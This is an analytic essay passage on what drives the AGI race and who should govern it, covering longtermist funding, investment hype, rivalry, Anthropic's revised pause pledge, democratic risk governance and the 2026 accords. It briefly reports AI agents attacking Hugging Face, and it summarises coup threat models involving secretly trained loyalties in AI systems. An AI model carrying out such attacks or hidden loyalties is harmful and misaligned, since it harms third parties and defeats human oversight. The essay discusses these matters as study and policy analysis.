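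In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story for Fortune, wrote that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" is a strong word for a programme whose funder had advertised for applicants, but a member of the public dealing with a Senate office would probably not have known who paid the fellow there.

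The objection about conflict of interest is stronger than the one about secrecy. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Open Philanthropy had such an interest, because it had backed OpenAI early on and its co-founder was married to the president of Anthropic. Even a fellow who gave honest advice could owe the job to people with a view about which dangers matter most.

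The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* also describes RAND's role. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, whom the article calls close to effective altruism, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due from the White House. As RAND's head, he had reasons to talk up its influence to staff, but President Biden did sign his executive order on AI later that month.

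None of this did much to help companies build AGI faster. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government, and the export controls limited China's access to advanced chips. The fellowships are good evidence that donors with longtermist sympathies gained influence over American policy, but weak evidence that those donors drive the race. The export controls did, however, reflect a view of AI as a contest with China.

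### What happened when the movement lost influence

If longtermist belief keeps companies racing, the race should have slowed when the movement's institutions failed.

The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's main vehicle for longtermist giving, opened in February 2022. Its team hoped to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. Nick Beckstead, who had argued in his thesis for the overwhelming importance of the far future, ran it. By September it had committed about $160 million. The whole team resigned in November as FTX collapsed, and many of the people the fund had promised to support had to look for money elsewhere. FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. Its bankruptcy administrators sold that stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors.

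A year after the collapse, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the directors who voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and both women left the board. The dispute wasn't only about safety, so it is an imperfect test, but it showed how little a non-profit board could do against the staff and the main investor.

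Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had done more than any other academic body to make existential risk a subject of research. Oxford University closed it in April 2024, and Bostrom left the university. The philosophy faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

The race sped up throughout these years. Torres could answer that the ideas no longer depended on a charitable fund or an Oxford institute because people inside the laboratories already held them. That is plausible, and Karnofsky's move to Anthropic is an example. The race may also have lost a restraint, since most longtermists favour caution. On either account, the companies can keep racing without the movement's institutions.

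### How a promise brings in money

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* explains how a machine that doesn't exist can attract investment. A company describes a future in which AGI cures disease or ends scarcity. The description is vague enough for many investors to see something they want in it, and makes that future seem close enough that they fear missing out. Their money pays for chips and researchers, who produce a better chatbot, which makes the next, larger promise easier to believe.

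Vagueness also makes it hard to show that the promise has failed. A company that promises AGI can change the date, the definition or the application, whereas everyone can see that a company has failed if it promises insulin and can't make it. The paper finds nine kinds of uncertainty that help to sustain the promise, including what AGI means, when it will arrive, how it will make money and whether it will kill people.

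Venture capitalists have a particular reason to like such promises, because they expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few enormous successes. A 1% chance of owning a business worth $10 trillion is worth $100 billion on paper, so an investor can think AGI very unlikely and still pay a lot for a share of it. A warning that AGI might end the world can also attract investors, because it implies that the product will be extraordinarily powerful.

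The paper is theoretical. It draws on public statements by AGI leaders but doesn't sample them systematically, so a reader can't tell how typical those statements are. It also wrongly dates the open letter calling for a pause to six days after Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. The letter had appeared in March. The mistake matters a little because the paper treats the two events as part of one wave of publicity.

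The paper's strongest examples are the sums OpenAI raised. Microsoft agreed to a $10 billion partnership in January 2023, and in April 2025 SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion that valued the company at $300 billion. According to the paper, AGI still had no clear path to profit. That remains true of AGI itself, but customers now pay a lot for the systems companies build while pursuing it. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). Investors no longer have to believe in utopia to want a share, though revenue isn't profit and the valuation still assumes very fast growth.

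*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* uses a more systematic method to study what executives say. It starts with 19 people who run or finance the leading AI companies, selects the seven who had written most about AI and society, and analyses two texts from each, dating from 2017 to 2025. The paper labels individual sentences, for example as promising a utopia or admitting a risk, and scores each text for how strongly it presents technology as the answer to social problems.

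Ten of the 14 texts combine the promise of a near-utopia with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Thirteen admit some risk but then justify it, minimise it or offer a solution, often a technical one. Andreessen's manifesto admits no risks. Five of the seven executives became more enthusiastic over time. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued for regulation in 2020, but by 2025 he was warning that policy should not hold back innovation.

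With two texts per person, it is hard to tell whether someone changed their mind or was writing for a different audience. Altman's two texts, both from 2024, score very differently. Dario Amodei wrote the most critical text in the collection, about his company's safety policy, and a year later published a long essay on the benefits of AI. The selection also leaves out Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who had published nothing long enough to qualify. Both founded AGI laboratories before there was much money in the field, so they are among the people most relevant to whether belief drives the race.

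Public texts can show what executives promise, but not why they promise it, because a sincere believer and a cynical fundraiser could write the same essay. They also can't show whether investors invested because of those promises. The paper therefore makes no claims about how the texts affect readers. To measure the effect on investment, researchers would need to compare how much similar companies raised with and without talk of AGI.

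The largest spenders don't depend on venture capital. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, about $2 billion a day, they would spend the Future Fund's entire $160 million in about two hours. They pay for much of this from the profits of existing businesses, such as advertising and cloud computing, and some of the new data centres will serve those businesses whether or not AGI arrives.

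These sums make it very hard to explain the present race by philanthropy. They fit the money explanation well, but a company might also spend this much out of fear.

### The fear of coming second

Fear of a rival was present at OpenAI's founding. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which later became public in a lawsuit, Altman wrote that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google, which already owned DeepMind, to do it first.

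In Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the stronger claim that Hassabis planned to become an "AGI dictator" and that OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent it. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years after it began, so he didn't witness this. Emails from 2017 that came out in the same lawsuit confirm that OpenAI's founders feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, but they don't show that he planned one.

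Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, explain how this fear can sustain itself. Their essay is conceptual and historical, and doesn't code a set of texts. They trace the argument to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who declared in 1983 that a technological singularity was coming. Ten years later he added competition to his reasons. He expected people to do anything to build a superintelligence first, because whoever did would gain so much.

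Fisher and Severini argue that anyone confident that AGI is coming must assume that intelligence doesn't have to be biological, that long historical trends are a good guide to the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. As evidence against the last assumption, they cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. AI has improved very quickly since they wrote, but that doesn't make AGI inevitable, because someone has to pay for each new generation of models. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

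Rivalry explains why so many different companies have joined the race better than longtermist belief does. Meta grew out of a social network, Amazon out of a bookshop and the Chinese company DeepSeek out of a hedge fund, and none of them has a longtermist history. Google's Sundar Pichai told investors in 2024 that the risk of spending too little on AI was much greater than the risk of spending too much. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse.

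Belief still plays a part, because people would not fear losing a race to build AGI if they thought it was impossible. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his company's goal. People can believe AGI is possible without any interest in transhumanism, so a competitor who rejected every idea in the TESCREAL bundle might still race to build it.

Governments add to the pressure. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* describes how governments' attitudes changed between late 2023, when 28 countries signed a declaration on the dangers of AI, and early 2025, when US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. In between, Chinese models improved and Americans elected Donald Trump, whose administration backed a $500 billion data-centre project led by OpenAI. Executives have an incentive to exaggerate the Chinese threat,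 since it helps them argue for subsidies and against regulation, but DeepSeek's models gave them a real competitor to cite.

The clearest recent example of rivalry's influence is Anthropic's change to its safety policy. The 2023 version committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026, Anthropic removed that pledge. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

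This is what the rivalry explanation predicts. The company's staff still believed in the danger, so if that belief had been enough to control the company's behaviour, it would have kept the pledge. But money could also explain the change. A company that paused alone would lose customers and investors as well as its place in the race, and an outsider can't easily tell which loss it feared more.

A company that races only out of fear should welcome a verifiable deal with competitors to slow down, while one that races for profit should resist any deal that reduces its sales. Amodei's call in September 2026 for companies to coordinate their pace fits the fear explanation, though a company gives up much less by making such a call than by pausing. OpenAI had already stopped some of its training for two weeks that summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite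 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). So competition doesn't rule out short pauses after a serious accident, even without an agreement.

### Did cautious founders speed up the race?

Some critics inside the AI safety movement accuse their own side of starting the race. Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find money, OpenAI's founders started it because they distrusted DeepMind, and some OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI wasn't careful enough. They all wanted to make AGI safer, but each effort added a competitor. Brennan told Religion News Service about parties where half the guests think the other half is "driving humanity extinct".

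The founders reply that someone would have built AGI anyway, so staying out would have left it to less careful people. A laboratory at the frontier can study the most dangerous models directly and show other companies and governments that safety measures are practical. There is some evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, and sixteen companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

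The charge is strongest against OpenAI. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but was slow to sell products based on it. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 alarmed Google's management and pushed the company to release its own chatbot within months. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. This delayed the race by a few months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic could cite this as proof that abstaining doesn't work, but the argument is weaker because OpenAI was also founded by people worried about AI.

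"Someone else will do it" is also an excuse that every competitor can use, including the careless ones. The claim becomes truer as more people act on it, which Fisher and Severini point out about belief in AGI generally.

The dispute depends on whether a careful company reduces the risk by joining the race more than the extra competition increases it, which some invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a careless company that builds AGI first has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 10% chance. If a careful company joins the race and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to about 16.7%. Its founders have made the world safer unless the extra competition makes everyone hurry enough to add more than 3.3 percentage points to the risk. If competition also forces the careful company to give up half of its safety advantage, raising its risk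 to 15%, that margin shrinks to 1.7 points.

Nobody knows the real figures or can rerun the past decade without OpenAI or Anthropic. But the founders' reply depends on the careful company staying careful as the race gets harder. Anthropic may still take more precautions than its rivals, but since February 2026 its promise to pause has depended on its lead over them.

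## Who should decide which future AI is built for?

Nobody outside Anthropic had a vote when the company dropped its pledge to pause. Carla Cremer and Luke Kemp had already asked who should have a say in such decisions. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the study of existential risk relies on the values of a small group and could itself make a catastrophe more likely. Both worked in the field they were criticising, Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and both describe themselves as longtermists.

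### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism the "techno-utopian approach". Its followers believe that a civilisation with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, mostly in posthuman lives. They count any permanent failure to build such a civilisation as an existential catastrophe, and think people have an overwhelming duty to prevent one. Cremer and Kemp find this outlook in Bostrom's papers and in the field's best-known popular books, including *The Precipice*. They present it as an ideal type, like "capitalism", so a writer can fit it without accepting every part.

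Some of the paper's early reviewers denied that this approach dominates the field, or even that it exists. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, by Beard and Torres, divides the field's history into three waves and calls the first explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian. If they are right, the label "techno-utopian" fits the founders better than the researchers who came later.

The evidence that few people share these values is thin. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, but no rival theory came close to a majority either. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men, with a median age in the early thirties, but it doesn't show what everyone else thinks of transhumanist ideas. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people would accept the premises,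 and call for more surveys.

They object to letting one uncommon view define catastrophe for everybody while philosophers still disagree about it, though they acknowledge that an unpopular view can be true. They would therefore study what could kill people, and how likely it is, separately from which futures are worth having. A geologist can estimate the chance of a huge eruption without deciding whether humanity should settle the galaxy. This separation might also stop journalists from reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate as the chance of extinction, since the estimate also covers disasters that people would survive.

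Risks from AI are harder than other risks to separate from questions about what people should want. If machines ran the world and kept people comfortable, a researcher couldn't say whether that was a catastrophe without some view on those questions.

### When prevention is dangerous

When the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses risk, it considers the size of a hazard, who is exposed, how vulnerable those people are and what harm the response might do. Cremer and Kemp give the example of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The particles might do little direct harm, but if a war or a solar flare stopped the spraying for long, the warming that the particles had been masking would arrive very quickly.

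Cremer and Kemp think existential-risk researchers neglect the harm that responses to a risk can do. Ord ranks AI as the largest risk of the century, yet recommends research on aligned AGI instead of a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp suspect that writers like him assume nobody can stop a useful technology, and they offer weather modification as a counterexample. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt its enemy's supply lines, and a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed further research. The example is encouraging, but weather control never worked very well, and AI companies already earn billions from working products.

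Some safety researchers argue for delay. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends developing AI slowly until existential risk is negligible, for example below 0.001% a century. It argues, as Bostrom did in 2003, that even people who hope for a vast future should put safety ahead of speed. But a few researchers chose that figure, and the people who would bear the risk, or die waiting for a cure during the delay, might choose a different one.

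Cremer and Kemp also worry about emergency powers. Frightened governments often take powers they later keep, and no threat is more frightening than extinction. The nuclear threat led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

This is why Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" alarms them. Bostrom supposes that some future invention might by default destroy civilisation, and considers what could prevent that. One possibility he describes is that everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officers monitor the recordings and send police or drones to stop anyone who seems dangerous.

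Several commenters on *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer's forum post about the paper, thought this reading was unfair. Bostrom says that such measures might be necessary if his hypothesis is true, but he isn't sure it is, and he discusses how a despot could abuse the measures. Cremer answered that Bostrom had published in a policy journal, included a box of policy implications, and urged readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider fundamental changes. A politician looking for an excuse may ignore that Bostrom's argument is conditional and not a proposal. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, notes that politicians and policy reports now mention existential risk much more often.

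### The remedy and its reception

Cremer and Kemp want the field to recruit people with more varied values and put its policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens. They think citizens would block the worst ideas, such as sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future.

They also cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group can solve a problem better than a group of the best individual solvers. Hong and Page assumed that everyone wants the same thing and can recognise a better answer when someone finds it. Their result is a good reason to bring more kinds of people into the search for ways to prevent a pandemic. It is less useful for choosing between futures, because people disagree about which they want.

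Cremer's post was mostly about how colleagues had treated the paper. She and Kemp had written 28 versions and consulted more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected scepticism. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Some people, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Cremer said she didn't know whether the fear was justified.

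Funders replied that critics would not face retaliation. MacAskill offered to fund or otherwise help with detailed criticism of longtermism. A commenter who made grants wrote that the paper would not count against Cremer and Kemp. Another wrote that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy. Despite these assurances, a young researcher who depends on a few donors may still keep quiet, even if the donors wouldn't mind criticism. The following year, effective altruists held a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement. The top prizes went to technical reviews of cost-effectiveness models and of an AI forecast, which do not threaten anyone's position.

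A commenter called Rubi thought Cremer and Kemp had covered too much and argued it poorly. Rubi said they questioned "differential" development, the idea behind Buterin's d/acc, without presenting the case for it, and ignored the difficulty of including future generations in a democratic process. Cremer replied that the paper should be read as a list of open questions, like a research agenda. That is a fair answer about differential development, where Cremer and Kemp mainly say that evidence is missing, but a poor one about future generations, because they firmly favour democracy in the paper.

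### Public judgment and its limits

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House science office, made a similar case about AI in *Science* in July 2023. In "AI safety on whose terms?", they argued that engineers can't make AI safe by technical means alone, because the danger also depends on the people and institutions that use it. If engineers perfected a way to make an AI obey its owner, a dictator could use it as easily as a hospital could. They concluded that no group of experts should decide alone which harms count or which values AI should follow. They also wanted a public debate on whether anyone should build "god-like" systems at all.

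Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AGI. They don't consider it a flaw that definitions of AGI contain values. But if only large companies promote a vision of AGI, power determines whose values win, whether or not the result is legitimate.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic had already written, though the public gave more weight to impartiality and to the needs of disabled people. Anthropic then trained a test model on the public's version, so ordinary people can write rules that engineers can use. But Anthropic chose the question, which was about how a chatbot should behave, not whether to build a more powerful one.

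Voters do not reliably press governments to prepare for rare disasters. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation, although a dollar spent on preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. Voters would also have no earlier AI catastrophe to remind them of the risk.

Most people don't begin with a longtermist view of extinction, either. In 2019 the psychologist Stefan Schubert and two colleagues tested a version of Parfit's thought experiment in which the lesser disaster kills 80% of humanity. Only about a quarter of the control group agreed with Parfit that the greater difference lay between that disaster and extinction. Among people told to assume that survivors would have a very long and good future, about three-quarters agreed. A quick poll could therefore give little weight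 to future people, while an assembly that had time to consider them might reach a different view. Whoever wrote the assembly's briefing would strongly influence its answer.

Someone can speak for unborn people, who can't attend an assembly themselves. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can advise public bodies but not overrule them.

Deliberation also takes time. Kemp, Xu and colleagues, replying to a letter about their work on extreme climate change, concede that the IPCC is slow and that its need for consensus tends to weaken its conclusions, but they still value its legitimacy, credibility and experience. An assembly might meet for months, while OpenAI's agents carried out their attack on Hugging Face in three days. Many countries face a similar problem with interest rates, so elected politicians set the central bank's goal and experts make the frequent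 decisions. For AI, a public process could decide how much risk is acceptable, and an agency with inspectors could act quickly within that limit.

### Losing power without a machine revolt

Some existential-risk researchers have begun to study disasters in which people lose power without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, starts from the fact that states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have to take some account of what people want. If AI does the work and fights the wars, that need disappears. Each employer who automates a job may be acting sensibly, but people who lose their income also lose political influence, which makes it harder for them to win laws that would restore their income.

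Countries with oil offer a partial test, because a government funded by oil revenue needs its citizens' taxes less. Many such governments are autocratic. Norway's isn't, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Its example suggests that institutions can survive this change if they are already strong.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive existential risk, such as a sudden AI takeover, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. For example, faked videos might destroy public trust in officials while automation leaves many people poor. If hackers then shut down the power grid, people might ignore official instructions and the government might be unable to restore order.

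On this view, some of the present harms that critics care about are also early stages of an existential risk. But almost any harm weakens society a little, so it is hard to limit which harms count. Researchers would have to show which harms combine and how much damage a society can take, but so far they have mostly described scenarios.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider what happens when AI replaces the people a coup would need. A general who wants to seize a country depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems might not. Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers:

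- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him.
- A developer could secretly train a loyalty into systems that armies and governments later adopt.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and sharing the most powerful systems among several institutions. Better alignment alone wouldn't prevent a coup, and an AI that reliably obeyed the wrong person would make one easier. The same risk applies to proposals to end the AI race by moving all advanced AI into one closely guarded project, because the project's leaders would have sole access to it.

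### Agreement without a shared philosophy

Judges who disagree about why free speech matters can still agree that a newspaper may print a story. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed the same approach for people who worry about near-term AI risks and people who worry about long-term ones. The two groups could support a policy together without first settling which risks matter more.

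Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher argued in 2023 that people should separate the evaluation of a risk from the politics around it. Biologists and engineers should judge whether an AI could help someone make a virus, regardless of who gains from the answer. A company could be using fear of that risk to keep out competitors even if the risk is real.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Balint Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, reviews several hundred papers and finds a great deal of safety research on problems with current systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that defining safety by existential risk could exclude people who do this work and turn those who doubt the risk against safety measures in general. Roytburg and Miller also see common ground between ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who study how models work internally, because both want to understand opaque systems.

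The first four measures in the table could attract both sides. The last three are likely to divide them.

| Measure | Likely view of people who fear extinction | Likely view of people focused on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | They can reveal dangerous abilities | They can reveal discrimination |
| Compulsory incident reports | They give warning of systems escaping control | They stop companies from hiding injuries |
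| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can report reckless training | Staff and contractors can report abuse |
| Liability for harm | It makes haste more expensive | It compensates victims |
| Licences for the largest developers | They keep careless companies out | They may protect big companies from competition |
| A ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download | It keeps them from terrorists | It shuts out independent researchers and poorer countries |
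| One international AGI project | It could end the race | It concentrates power and still aims at AGI |

People would argue even over the shared measures once money ran short. An auditor with two weeks might have to choose between testing a model for help with biological weapons and testing it for bias in hiring. The law could require a minimum amount of testing for each. A moratorium on AGI divides people differently, since Torres and Yudkowsky both favour one and most accelerationists oppose it.

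### The slowdown and the accord of 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". The public would therefore have to agree even if scientists were satisfied, but the statement included no method for measuring public support.

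Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed a different process, with outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

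Evaluators inside a company can see much more than outsiders who test a finished product. But unless a law or contract lets them stop a release, they can only report what they find. An agreement between companies on the pace of AI development has a legitimacy problem, because patients waiting for new medicines and workers whose jobs are at risk would have no say in it. Competition authorities might also treat it as a cartel unless a government approved it.

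Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, the Associated Press reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all* (September 2026). The briefing let other governments hear the warning but gave them no control over either company.

Six days later, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). By contrast, California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53.

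The accord has more legitimacy than a private pact between the companies because Trump was elected. But Congress did not make it law, and people in other countries, who would also suffer in any catastrophe, had no vote. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026). Cremer and Kemp had warned about governments moving issues from ordinary politics to security officials in this way. An intelligence chief may know more about cyberattacks than most ministers, but he is used to working in secret.

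Surveys suggest that Americans want more than voluntary promises. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred speed. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, published the same year, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. The institute campaigns for such a ban, so its wording may be slanted, but Gallup also found that most people put safety ahead of speed.

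Most Americans don't trust the likely decision-makers, either. Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that about six in ten had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and about as many had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it well. All three surveys predate the events of 2026 and cover only the United States. The questions also left out the hardest trade-offs, such as whether people would accept a slower pace if it meant waiting longer for a cancer treatment.
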